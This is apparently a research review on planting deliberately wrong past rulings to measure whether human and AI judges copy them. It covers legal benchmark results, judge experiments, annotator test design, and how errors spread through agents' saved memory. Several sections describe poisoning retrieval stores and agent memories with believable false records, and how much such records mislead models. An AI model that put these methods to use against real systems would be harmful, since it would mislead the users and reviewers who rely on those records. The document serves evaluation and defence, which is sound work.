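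For GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers also varied how much of the text they altered, from 20% to 100% of the document chunks. With genuine documents, the model's accuracy was 88.4% in law and 82.9% in medicine. It fell to 35.7% and 65.2% when they altered 20% of the chunks, and to 14.8% and 50.5% when they altered all of them. In both fields, altering the first 20% lowered accuracy more than altering the remaining 80%.

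It is also unclear whether the wrong answer in the legal results was really wrong. If a regulation applies to all fishing voyages and replaces all temporary arrangements, it arguably does cover herring. A model that chose that option may have read the altered regulation correctly, and could only have found the original answer by remembering the genuine text or spotting the alteration. In medicine, a misleading passage doesn't change which disease the patient has. An evaluator who plants wrong rulings should therefore leave the written rules untouched, so that the judge can always discover the error.

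### Inapplicable statutes and worthless opinions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, used wrong answers that were closer to misapplied rules. They gave five language models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked which of four crimes the defendant had committed. The three wrong options came from crimes that ten law graduate students had identified as easy for legal professionals to confuse. In one case, a factory worker had caused a fire by breaking safety rules. The right answer was negligently causing a serious accident, and arson was one of the confusable crimes.

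The researchers then added text that favoured a wrong option. This was either the real statute for the confusable crime, with a note that the model could refer to it, or a sentence saying that someone thought the defendant had committed that crime. That person ranged from a pupil to a judge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one of two sets of cases. The last column gives a range because the paper's description of the prompts appears to swap the lawyer and the judge.

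| Model | Nothing added | Right statute | Wrong statute | Pupil's opinion | Lawyer's and judge's opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 61.0 to 62.7 |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4 | 83.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 49.7 to 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1 | 79.8 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 47.8 to 52.8 |
| LLaMA 3 | 67.9 | 83.4 | 47.1 | 42.3 | 37.9 to 38.8 |
| Farui (a legal model) | 84.9 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 74.3 | 55.5 to 66.0 |

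All five models lost more accuracy when the wrong opinion came from a lawyer or judge than when it came from a pupil, which is reasonable if the model treats the opinion as evidence. But a pupil's view of criminal law is almost no evidence, and it still lowered the models' accuracy by between 7 and 26 points. Naming a believable wrong answer may be enough to mislead the models. To confirm this, an evaluator would need to test the same sentence with the right crime in it, and *J&H* reports no such test for the opinions.

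The statutes did have this control. The wrong statute lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 4.6 points compared with no statute, but by 17.3 points compared with the right one. As with the recorded decisions in the refund experiments, comparing a misleading text only with no text can hide much of its effect.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Accuracy also reflects every mistake, including choosing a crime that the added text never mentioned.

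### Precedents that courts have overruled

Real case law contains many rulings that were once good law but no longer are. They seem ideal as planted errors because nobody has to invent them and their style is authentic. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether language models can recognise such rulings. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each pairing a decision with the earlier case or cases it explicitly overruled. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words.

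In the first task, the models had to name every case that the decision overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 73.3% of the pairs and GPT-5 in 71.2%, while two of the other three models succeeded in less than 3%. Some answers listed only one of several overruled cases. Others gave a case that the decision discussed but didn't overrule, or one that it didn't mention at all.

In the second task, the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, which it always had. GPT-5 got 75.4% right but answered "false" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.4% right, mostly because it answered "unknown" for 131 pairs. When the researchers asked instead whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models were right every time.

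Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models understand an earlier case can't overrule a later one but have trouble with the legal reasoning itself. The results don't fully support this, because the right answer was always "true" for the original question and always "false" for the reversed one. A model that tends to answer "false" would do much better on the reversed question even without any grasp of chronology.

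GPT-5 also did worse on older decisions. It named the overruled cases correctly for 82.5% of the decisions since 1954, 53.9% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35.3% of those before 1882, though the last figure is rough because the group contained only 17 pairs. An evaluator who plants old rulings therefore risks measuring how well the judge reads old legal language.

None of these tasks shows whether a model would follow an overruled case. The models had to find an overruling in a very long text, which is harder than reading a note that the return period changed in March. They also didn't have to decide a new dispute, and a model that recognises an overruling when asked could still copy the old decision when deciding one.

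The questions on EU law come somewhat closer. Some involved implicit repeal, in which a new law replaces an old one without naming it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.8% of these correctly with genuine documents but only 4.7% with altered ones. When the question was about a law that extended the application of another, it still answered 44.2% correctly with altered documents. Rules that lapse without explicit notice may therefore be an especially good source of errors, although these results share the problem that the altered texts changed the law.

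To test overruled precedents properly, an evaluator could give one group of judges the current rules, the date they took effect, and one precedent dated before the change. A comparison group would see the same case, but decided as the new rules require and dated after the change. A third condition without dates would show whether judges use them.

### Checking the errors before the test

An evaluator can check believability and wrongness separately before any judge sees the planted rulings. To measure believability, the evaluator asks readers who know nothing about the experiment to decide each target case under the written rules, without precedents. The share who reach the planted ruling shows how believable the error is. These readers should come from the same pool as the human judges in the test. For an AI judge, the share must come from the same model's rulings without precedents, because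 the model may not make the same mistakes as people.

It takes many readers to measure precisely how often a single target misleads people. If 3 of 20 readers reach the wrong ruling, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. It is therefore better to sort targets into a few groups, such as obvious, moderate and very believable errors, and calculate one share for each group. The evaluator should use one set of readers to sort the targets and another to calculate the shares. Otherwise, some targets will land in the most believable group just because unusually many of their readers happened to make a mistake.

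The blind readers judge the target, but the planted precedents have to be believable too. Another group can rate how likely a trained clerk would be to make each planted ruling. These ratings matter most for errors that include reasons, because a tempting wrong answer can still have an absurd explanation.

Using a language model for the ratings is cheaper but risky, because the results can depend on which model does the scoring. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) studied whether models write less accurate texts from data they consider false. Texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the scorer was Kimi K3, which the researchers chose for its agreement with human annotators. The difference was three to four times as large when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did the scoring. Evaluators who use AI ratings should first compare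 them with human ratings on a sample.

Next, experts in the rules check every planted error. They need to decide independently, without seeing the recorded decision, how the old case should have come out and how the target should. If an expert considers the planted ruling defensible in either case, the evaluator should drop the pair. The experts also need to be able to answer that the facts are insufficient, as Yao and colleagues' annotators could. Those annotators agreed with all 20 decisions they checked, but with so small a sample, up to about 14% of all the precedents could still be disputable.

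Expert agreement is especially important for the most believable errors. When 45% of readers reach the "wrong" ruling, they may be making a common mistake, such as counting days from delivery, or the rule may allow two readings. The evaluator can't tell which from the percentage alone. If the experts all give the same answer and can point to the words that settle it, the evaluator can treat the ruling as an error.

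Finally, each precedent with a planted error needs a matching version with the right decision. This is easy for a bare reversal, since only the decision changes. If the precedents include reasons, the two versions should have the same length and tone and cite the same number of rules. Otherwise a judge might follow the wrong ruling more often just because it was explained more carefully. Matching the length isn't enough. Molfetta and colleagues' altered texts had almost the same average length as the originals, but the altered legal texts often had their passages in a different order, which could itself have influenced the models.

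The evaluator can test whether the wrong and correct versions match in style by showing people the reasons for each, without the facts or the rules, and asking which is wrong. If people guess correctly much more than half the time, the style gives the error away.

### Believable errors and raw match rates

The blind readers' rulings are also needed to interpret the results. Suppose an evaluator plants errors at three levels of believability, one per target, and gets the match rates in the table. The copying probability comes from the formula that removes errors the judges would have made anyway. The last column shows the match rate expected from judges who treat a past ruling as 80% reliable evidence, if their confidence in each answer equals the share of blind readers who choose it.

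| Planted error | Blind readers who reach the wrong ruling | Match rate | Copying probability | Match rate if judges weigh the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 2% | 12% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Moderately believable | 15% | 40% | 0.29 | 41% |
| Very believable | 45% | 60% | 0.27 | 77% |

The judges are about as likely to copy the very believable errors as the moderate ones, although the match rate is 60% for the very believable errors and 40% for the moderate ones. Among blind readers, who see no precedent, 45% make the very believable error and 15% make the moderate one. The copying probability is therefore (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.55, or 0.27, for the very believable errors and (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.85, or 0.29, for the moderate ones. The 20-point increase in the match rate comes entirely from mistakes that the judges would have made anyway.

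The step from obvious to moderate errors is different because the copying probability itself nearly triples. That isn't necessarily a fault, because judges who weigh the evidence would be expected to match moderate errors at close to the observed rate of 40%. Judges rarely repeat obvious errors, but they do so somewhat more often than the evidence justifies, 12% of the time instead of 8%.

Very believable errors also require more data. If each percentage in the table came from 200 independent rulings, the margin of error for the copying probability would be about 5 points for the obvious errors, 9 for the moderate ones and 15 for the very believable ones. The margin grows because fewer judges would have got the case right by themselves, and copying can be detected only in those judges. Most of the planted errors should therefore be moderately believable, with a few obvious ones to identify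 judges who follow even clearly wrong rulings.

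## Experiments with human judges and annotators

Legal scholars have run a few experiments that randomly assigned precedents to human judges. The precedents favoured one side or the other, but none was deliberately wrong, and following them was not a mistake. No published experiment appears to have shown annotators deliberately wrong past rulings either, so most of what we know about people comes from courts.

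### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly altered for the experiment. They reported 32 judges in one version of the abstract and 31 in later work. The briefs were fictitious and focused on one easily understood legal issue.

The researchers independently varied a weak precedent, which supported either the defendant or the other side, and a legally irrelevant description of the defendant, which made him more or less sympathetic. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would have the stronger effect.

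The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions. But the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent (presumably percentage points) between the two descriptions of the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics.

With about 16 judges per precedent, this experiment could easily have missed a large effect. By a standard calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 50 points or more. It would have missed a 42-point effect, the size of DeepSeek's label effect on the refund requests, about a third of the time. The 45-point difference has a margin of error of around 30 points.

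Even a precise result of zero wouldn't show that the judges would resist a planted error. A judge can have equally good legal reasons to follow a weak precedent or to set it aside.

### Judges in seven countries

In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) repeated the approach with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The judges again had up to 55 minutes for an international criminal appeal, and this time they also set a prison sentence. Each received a precedent that went against the defendant, in his favour or strongly in his favour. These were *horizontal precedents*, meaning rulings by a court of the same rank. The researchers also varied how sympathetic the defendant was and included a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor, a number with no legal bearing on the case.

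The precedent effect was barely detectable. Spamann and colleagues estimated it to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and the sentence anchors, and their data ruled out a much larger one. This is better evidence of a weak effect than the 2016 result, because a comparison between two precedents involved about 200 judges instead of 32. Such a comparison could still have missed an effect of 10 or 15 points.

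The judges' use of documents and their written reasons differed from country to country, but showed no visible difference between common law and civil law traditions. Courts in common law countries such as the United States and India treat precedents as a source of law, whereas courts in civil law countries such as France and Germany traditionally give them less formal authority.

Chinese judges are an exception to the weak effect of precedent. In Liu, Klöhn and Spamann's *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (2021), precedent seemed to have a significant influence on their decisions. The judges spent more time reading prior cases than statutes and typically opened the prior cases first. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in past surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role in their rulings.

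Averaging results over seven countries can hide an influence of precedent in one of them. An apparent influence in a single country can also be a coincidence. If precedent had no effect anywhere and researchers tested each country separately, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be about 30%.

In both groups, the judges' written reasons were also a poor guide to how much they relied on precedents. The American judges discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions, while the Chinese judges studied by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann rarely mentioned the precedent that seemed to influence them. Counting citations would have overestimated reliance in the first group and underestimated it in the second. A log of which documents each judge opened, like the one Spamann and colleagues kept, is more useful because it can identify judges who never read the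 precedent, though it can't prove that the precedent influenced a ruling.

### When the law itself changes

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested whether judges follow the law at all. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The experiment varied which law applied, whether that law was a rule or a standard, and legally irrelevant reasons for sympathy. A *rule* settles the question in advance, while a *standard* leaves room for judgment. For an accident abroad, a rule might require the law of the place where it happened, and a standard the law of the place most closely connected to the dispute.

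Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered. The large effect of the defendant's description in the 2016 experiment may therefore depend on the case, or may have been partly due to chance in a small sample. Klerman and Spamann's experiment was also small, with about 30 judges on each side of a comparison, so it would reliably detect only effects of about 36 percentage points or more.

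If people's rulings barely depend on the rules even without a misleading precedent, many of the errors they make when shown a planted ruling will not come from copying it. A test on people therefore needs to measure the error rate without precedents, just as a test on AI judges does.

In their review of this research, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) describe the effect of law in direct experiments as puzzlingly weak and note that few such experiments exist. Many more studies have looked at influences outside the law, but Holste and Spamann argue that these can't replace a direct test. If sympathy and anchors explain only a little of the variation in rulings, the rest could come from the law or from other, unmeasured irrelevant influences.

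### Case summaries on Wikipedia

The judges in these experiments knew they were taking part in an exercise, but the Irish judges in Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues' *Trial by Internet* (2022) were doing their normal work and did not know about the experiment. Wikipedia had hardly any articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions before faculty and law students wrote 154 for the study. The researchers published 77 of them, chosen at random, and held back the other 77 for comparison.

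Publishing a Wikipedia article about a decision led judges to cite it more often, and the wording of their judgments came to resemble the article's account of the case. Lawyers could have caused the extra citations by finding cases on Wikipedia and putting them in their arguments, so the researchers looked for signs of who had used the site. If lawyers on both sides relied on it, judges should cite the cases with articles more often both when approving and when rejecting them. But if judges or their clerks used Wikipedia to find support for a conclusion, only the approving citations should increase. Thompson and colleagues concluded that judges sometimes consult Wikipedia instead of carefully studying the law.

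Thompson and colleagues counted citations and compared texts, but did not measure whether the articles changed who won, so their findings do not contradict the weak precedent effects in the laboratory. A judge can decide a case on other grounds and then look for precedents to cite, which would leave a clear trace in the judgment without affecting the outcome. In a planted-error test, the evaluator should therefore count rulings that match the planted decision separately from citations of the planted case.

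### Law students and GPT-4o on the same appeal

Judges are hard to recruit, so many researchers would rather test students. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the same case. The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy but not on the law, while the students' decisions depended on the law but not on sympathy. The groups also differed in which documents they read and in the reasons they wrote. Even with so few judges, these differences were too large to be plausibly due to chance.

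Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy had no effect. They tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a "formalist judge", after the theory that judges should reach decisions from legal materials alone.

The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o weighed the precedent or copied its outcome, because following the precedent was legally acceptable in every condition. An evaluator could test this by adding a clear written rule that contradicts the precedent and takes priority over it.

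The case may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) identifies it as a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the first experiment had been public since 2016. Prior exposure alone wouldn't explain why the decision changed with the precedent, but it could have helped the model identify the important legal issue.

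The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a follow-up. It compared AI models with the judges from Klerman and Spamann's experiment on a choice-of-law problem, in which the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and without error.

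This is encouraging evidence that AI judges can apply written law, at least in one problem. It doesn't show what they would do with a wrong past ruling, because the other materials did not contradict the law the way a planted error would. The comparison with people also depends on what counts as an error. When the law is a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion the standard allows.

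Posner doubted that such consistency justifies replacing judges with AI models. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. His doubt concerns hard cases where applying the law strictly seems unfair. For a refund desk with clear rules about deadlines, consistency is closer to what the company wants, as long as the model follows the rules rather than copying an old mistake.

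### Legal doctrine and AI clerks

Courts are more likely to use AI models as assistants than as judges. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) examines whether legal doctrine, the established framework of tests and precedents in an area of law, improves such assistants' work. The experiment addressed the worry that an AI clerk might introduce ideological bias, or that the parties might manipulate it with carefully worded submissions.

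Seven models received the facts of cases about freedom of assembly at the European Court of Human Rights. They had to predict whether the court would find a violation and explain why. The researchers compared six conditions:

| Condition | What the model received besides the facts |
|---|---|
| No context | Nothing |
| Doctrinal outline | The court's four stages of analysis and the questions in each |
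| Similar text | Up to 20 passages from the court's guide to its case law, found by a search |
| Doctrine map | Precedents and questions from a network that links them to each legal test |
| Both, side by side | Passages and map in separate sections |
| Both, combined | An outline that GPT-5 had built from the two |

To build the combined outline, GPT-5 identified the important questions, attached relevant precedents and marked each question as critical, important or routine. It was not supposed to predict the outcome. The model under test then had to reach its own decision.

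The newest models did well without any added material, but retrieving doctrine brought both the outcomes and the reasons significantly closer to those of the human judges. So that the models couldn't recall the answers, Engel and colleagues based their main analysis on 13 cases that the court decided after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended. This precaution is weaker for the combined outline, since GPT-5's training data extend to September 2024 and may include some of those decisions. With 13 cases, one changed prediction moves a model's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points.

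All of the doctrine was genuine, so the experiment can't show whether the models applied the precedents or copied their outcomes. A version with errors could reverse the outcome of one retrieved precedent and leave the court's legal tests intact. If doctrine constrains the model, those tests should help it detect that the reversed outcome doesn't fit. But doctrine might help spread the error if it only makes precedents easier to find.

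### What annotators have in common with judges

The Reddit users and crowdworkers in the case law grounding experiments come closest to annotators who rule with the help of stored precedents, but they saw only genuine past decisions.

The court experiments are also a poor guide to annotators. Federal judges are used to reaching their own conclusions and explaining them, while an annotator usually decides many small cases in a row and may have little reason to question an official record. Annotators might therefore be more like the law students, whose decisions followed the precedent. But elite students have practised legal reasoning for years, and most crowdworkers have not. Holste and Spamann concluded that people without legal training usually behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. A company that wants to know how its annotators treat wrong rulings will have to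 test them.

Such a test can be much more precise than the experiments with judges, because an annotator can decide dozens of cases in the time a judge needed for one appeal. The calculation used above for the judge experiments gives the number of rulings needed with each kind of precedent:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the label effect the test should detect, and p is the average error rate. The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The table uses p = 50%, which requires the most data. In the last column, each annotator decides eight test cases, four beside a correct precedent and four beside a planted error.

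| Label effect to detect | Annotators needed if each gives one ruling | Annotators needed if each decides eight test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 784 | 98 |
| 20 points | 196 | 25 |
| 30 points | 88 | 11 |

These numbers assume the rulings are independent. But some annotators will copy more than others, so a test with only 11 people would be weak evidence about the rest of the workforce. The evaluator should also rotate the precedents, so that half of the annotators see each target with the correct decision and the other half see it with the reversed decision.

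Planting more errors per person saves recruitment costs but makes the test less realistic. If the eight test cases are part of a batch of 40, an annotator sees four wrong precedents, or one for every ten targets. Someone who notices two or three of them may start checking every past ruling. If the cases are in random order, comparing responses to the first and fourth planted errors would show whether annotators grow more suspicious.

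### Consent and debriefing

A planted-error test deceives its participants, at least briefly. If researchers disclose on the consent form that some past rulings are wrong, annotators will check them more carefully than usual, and the test will underestimate how much they copy. Without that disclosure, they can't consent to the deception. A reasonable compromise is to tell them beforehand that the study includes material that may be inaccurate and that they will learn the study's full purpose afterwards. After that explanation, they should be able to withdraw their answers.

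The experiments with judges were easier to run because the judges knew the case was an exercise and no real defendant depended on the result. Spamann and Klöhn wrote to the judges beforehand and reserved time for discussion afterwards. A company's annotators are in a weaker position than federal judges because they may fear losing work if they refuse. The evaluator should let them decline without losing pay and keep individual results from the managers who assess their performance.

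Thompson and colleagues did not ask the Irish judges for consent because asking would have revealed the experiment. The ethics boards of two universities approved the study, and the articles were accurate, so a judge who relied on one was unlikely to be misled. Planted rulings are wrong, so a secret test on live cases could lead a judge to wrongly refuse a refund or remove a lawful comment. The evaluator should use closed cases or hold back the judge's new rulings until someone has checked them.

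In the debriefing, annotators should see each altered ruling together with the correct decision and the words of the rule that settle it. Telling them only that some rulings were false isn't enough, because a person who accepted a wrong approval may also have adopted the interpretation of the rule behind it, such as counting a return period from delivery instead of purchase, and may go on using it after forgetting the case. Giving annotators a few new cases without precedents some days later would test whether the correction worked.

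### Protecting the labels and the store

Annotators' rulings during the test look like ordinary labels. In a test with 98 annotators and four planted errors each, 392 rulings are directly exposed to the errors. If the label effect is 30 percentage points, about 118 of those rulings will be wrong because of the planted decisions. A model trained on these labels could learn the error that the evaluator invented.

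The safest arrangement is to run the test on copies of old cases and save all the answers in a separate database. This includes answers on ordinary cases later in the same batch, because an annotator who has picked up a wrong reading can apply it to those too. The planted rulings should exist only on the test screens. If the evaluator puts them in the live store, colleagues outside the test may retrieve them, and somebody has to find and restore every altered record afterwards. Before the next training run, a search for the test cases' identification numbers can confirm that none is in the training data.

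Annotators might also stop trusting the real store of past rulings. Suppose the test lowers their estimate of its reliability from 80% to 60%. On a case they consider evenly balanced, they would then reach the right answer with a correct precedent 60% of the time instead of 80%. The test would have made their work worse to measure a problem that may have been small.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by explaining in the debriefing that the altered rulings were never in the live store and by giving the store's true error rate, if the company has audited it. They can then compare how often annotators agree with correct precedents before and after the test, and provide more training if agreement stays lower. Outside participants who never use the store again would avoid this problem, but they may treat precedents differently from the staff, just as the law students differed from the judges.

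## Studies of stores that save their own rulings

In the experiments described so far, the store of past rulings stayed fixed. For example, Yao and colleagues reversed up to half of the decisions in a store but never added DeepSeek's own rulings to it. A working refund desk would normally save its new rulings, so an error can spread. Suppose a clerk at the shop with the 14-day limit approves a late return because they counted from delivery instead of purchase. Another clerk finds this approval while deciding a similar case, copies it and saves the result. The store now contains two wrong approvals, and the search can retrieve either of them.

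### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by the average number of people that one infected person infects. The *reproduction number* of a wrong ruling, R, is the average number of new wrong stored rulings that it causes:

R = n × c × s

Here n is the number of later cases for which the search retrieves the wrong ruling, c is the probability of copying that ruling, and s is the probability that the copied ruling ends up in the store.

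If the search retrieves the wrong ruling for five later cases, the judge copies it 30% of the time, and the shop saves half of its rulings, then R = 5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each copy causes another 0.75 copies on average, so the second generation has 0.75², or 0.56, and the third has 0.42. Counting the first error, the total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 4

The shop therefore ends up with about four wrong rulings. If the search retrieves each wrong ruling for ten later cases instead of five, R is 1.5 and each generation is larger than the last. The first five generations contain about 20 copies, and the total has no limit.

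Individual errors can differ widely from these averages. If the later cases are independent, 44% of wrong rulings in the first example never produce a stored copy. In the second example, a chain that starts from one error still has a 37% chance of dying out.

R doesn't count the mistakes that a judge would have made anyway, but each of these that enters the store can start its own chain of wrong rulings. With R at 0.75, 100 such mistakes lead to about 400 wrong rulings in the store.

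### Where the formula breaks down

Some errors can multiply quickly even when the average R is below 1. Suppose one wrong ruling in ten concerns a common type of case, so the search retrieves it 41 times and each of the others once. The average is still five retrievals, and R is still 0.75. But each wrong ruling on the common type of case causes about six more (41 × 0.3 × 0.5), and the search will retrieve these copies just as often because they concern the same type of case.

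The formula also assumes that each wrong ruling acts independently of the others and that the store never fills up. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of harmful skills in coding agents' libraries, makes the same two assumptions when it defines a reproduction number for saved skills.

Judges often see several precedents together, which can change whether errors spread. Consider a judge who always follows the majority of three randomly retrieved rulings. When 30% of the stored rulings are wrong, this judge gets 21.6% of new cases wrong, so the store slowly improves. When 70% are wrong, the judge gets 78.4% of new cases wrong, so the store gets worse. An evaluator who planted one error in a clean store would conclude that R is zero, because one wrong ruling is never a majority of three.

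Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found a similar pattern in an agent that saves its conclusions and retrieves them later. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running code.) The more false records the agent retrieved, the more likely it was to copy the falsehood. No runs ended in an intermediate range of outcomes. In seven runs, errors took over, and four of these finished within two records of the calculated maximum of about 99%. When the researchers simulated a reader whose chance of copying didn't depend on the number of false records, 113 of 300 runs ended in the intermediate range.

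An average over such runs describes none of them, so an evaluator has to repeat the whole process many times and look at each outcome separately. The share of runs that errors took over changed by 50 percentage points when the search ranked records by similarity instead of giving each the same chance of retrieval. The agent's records were factual conclusions, and it had no written principle for judging which were right, so its exact copying rates don't apply to judges.

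New rulings also displace old ones from the search results. If a correct ruling on a more similar case pushes the error out of the top three, n falls. But copies of the error resemble the next case too, and may push out correct precedents.

An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by running two copies of the system whose stores are identical except that one contains the planted error and the other contains the correct decision. Both copies then decide the same new cases and save their rulings. The difference in the number of wrong rulings between the two stores includes errors copied from earlier copies, so the evaluator doesn't need a formula to add them up. Because rulings also vary by chance, the evaluator must repeat the comparison with many planted errors.

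### What happens when agents save their own work

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for deciding what to save, using three agents mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. The first answered clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code, the second planned a car's path for the next few seconds, and the third identified types of attack on internet-connected devices. For each new task, an agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks with their saved outputs. The memories started with 100 or 180 records, and the agents worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

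Under one rule, the memory stayed fixed, and under another, the agent saved everything. Under a third, a language model decided which outputs were good enough to save. The strictest rule saved only outputs that matched the known answer or, for driving, came close enough to the correct path. A program made this comparison, though Xiong and colleagues meant the rule to represent a human checker. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

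| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Work approved by a language model | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Correct work only | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for the health-records and driving agents, while saving only correct work was best for all three agents. Keeping errors out explains only part of that advantage. The health-records agent's fixed memory also held correct work, but only 100 records. Under the strictest rule, its memory grew to 1,012, so a new task was more likely to have a close match.

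The language model was a poor filter, but saving the outputs it approved still made the health-records agent almost twice as accurate as it was with the fixed memory. The model approved about 1,780 outputs, based only on whether it considered the task finished. The agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the saved work must have been wrong. Perhaps code with a mistake in it can still show the agent how to search the database, but a wrong "approve" gives a refund clerk no such help.

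Xiong and colleagues also found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the saved output. They call this *experience following*. This doesn't prove that the agent copied, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

A further test with the driving agent is better evidence. Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced the saved outputs with correct ones, much as a test of the label effect changes only the recorded decisions. The agent did worse with its own outputs from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent saved everything or saved whatever a language model approved. When it saved only successful work, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own outputs than with the correct ones.

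These agents retrieve, decide and save in the same loop as a judge with a growing store, but they had no written principles that could settle a task when an example was wrong. The network agent is the most like a judge because it chose one of 34 labels for each case. The storage rule mattered least for this agent, whose accuracy varied only from 60.00% to 63.33%, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,200 cases. Xiong and colleagues also didn't track individual errors, so nobody can calculate a reproduction number from their results.

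### Following one error through memory

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, did follow individual errors. They created 144 conversations of 15 turns each about matters such as a user's plans, preferences and routines. In the third turn, they gave the model either a correct answer or an almost identical one containing a false statement. The false statement could then persist because the model saved it to memory, or because the user asked a follow-up question that assumed it was true. They enabled these two routes separately and together to measure the effect of each.

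The error soon became rare in ordinary answers. With both routes open, it raised the share of Qwen2.5 7B's answers containing the false statement by 58 percentage points after one turn, but by only 4 points after twelve. For OLMo 3 7B, the increases were 64 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory, and a direct question could still bring out the false statement after it no longer appeared in ordinary answers. Memory was a stronger route than follow-up questions on both of these measures. An evaluator who looks only at ordinary new cases may therefore think an error has gone when those cases merely don't touch on it, whereas test cases close to the planted error would reveal it.

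The error gradually faded when the model rewrote its whole memory after every turn, but it stayed available when the model kept each exchange as a separate entry. A store of rulings usually keeps separate entries too, because a new ruling doesn't rewrite the old ones.

The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Xiao and colleagues used small models and analysed only the 120 to 125 conversations per model in which the error had reached the memory. The models also had no rule that could contradict a false statement about a user's plans. Follow-up questions probably matter less at a refund desk, because the next request usually comes from a different customer.

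Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, compared planted errors with harmless edits to their system's saved records. They used questions that the system had answered correctly about conversations containing text and images. In 133 tests, they changed the records to give a believable wrong value. In the comparison version, they only reordered the sentences. The system answered 45% of the questions wrongly with the distorted records and 2% with the reordered ones, a difference of 43 percentage points (35 to 53). It cited a distorted record in 97% of the wrong answers.

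The harm depended on whether the system had other evidence. Distorted records raised failures by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when other records or images did. A judge with written principles always has another source. When a rule clearly settles the case, the judge is more like the system that had other evidence. On a close call, the rules may offer so little guidance that the past ruling is the judge's main evidence. This would fit the larger label effects on borderline requests, though nobody has tested this explanation with rulings.

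Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time and asked their questions at the end of the conversation, so the wrong answers never entered the memory. Their experiment measures how one false record affects answers, which relates to c, but it does not estimate how many new errors the system would store.

### Removing an error and its copies

When a customer appeals and the shop corrects a ruling, the original may remain among its saved rulings. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents that save facts about a software project, such as whether part of it is protected from certain changes. If a saved fact is false, blocking a harmful action based on it doesn't correct the record, so the agent may try the same thing in its next task.

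Peng and colleagues tested 150 cases with corrupted records. An ordinary agent handled 38.7% correctly, compared with 93.3% for an agent that checked and repaired the relevant records before acting. They also found 40 possible examples of failures from outdated or wrong information in 100 real coding sessions, which suggests the problem also occurs outside laboratory tests. But an agent can often look up whether part of a project is protected, while deciding whether a scratch counts as damage requires interpretation.

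In Xiao and colleagues' conversations, restoring a correct memory removed 70.2% of the error's remaining effect. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. Xiao and colleagues made these repairs within three turns of the error, before it had much time to affect other entries.

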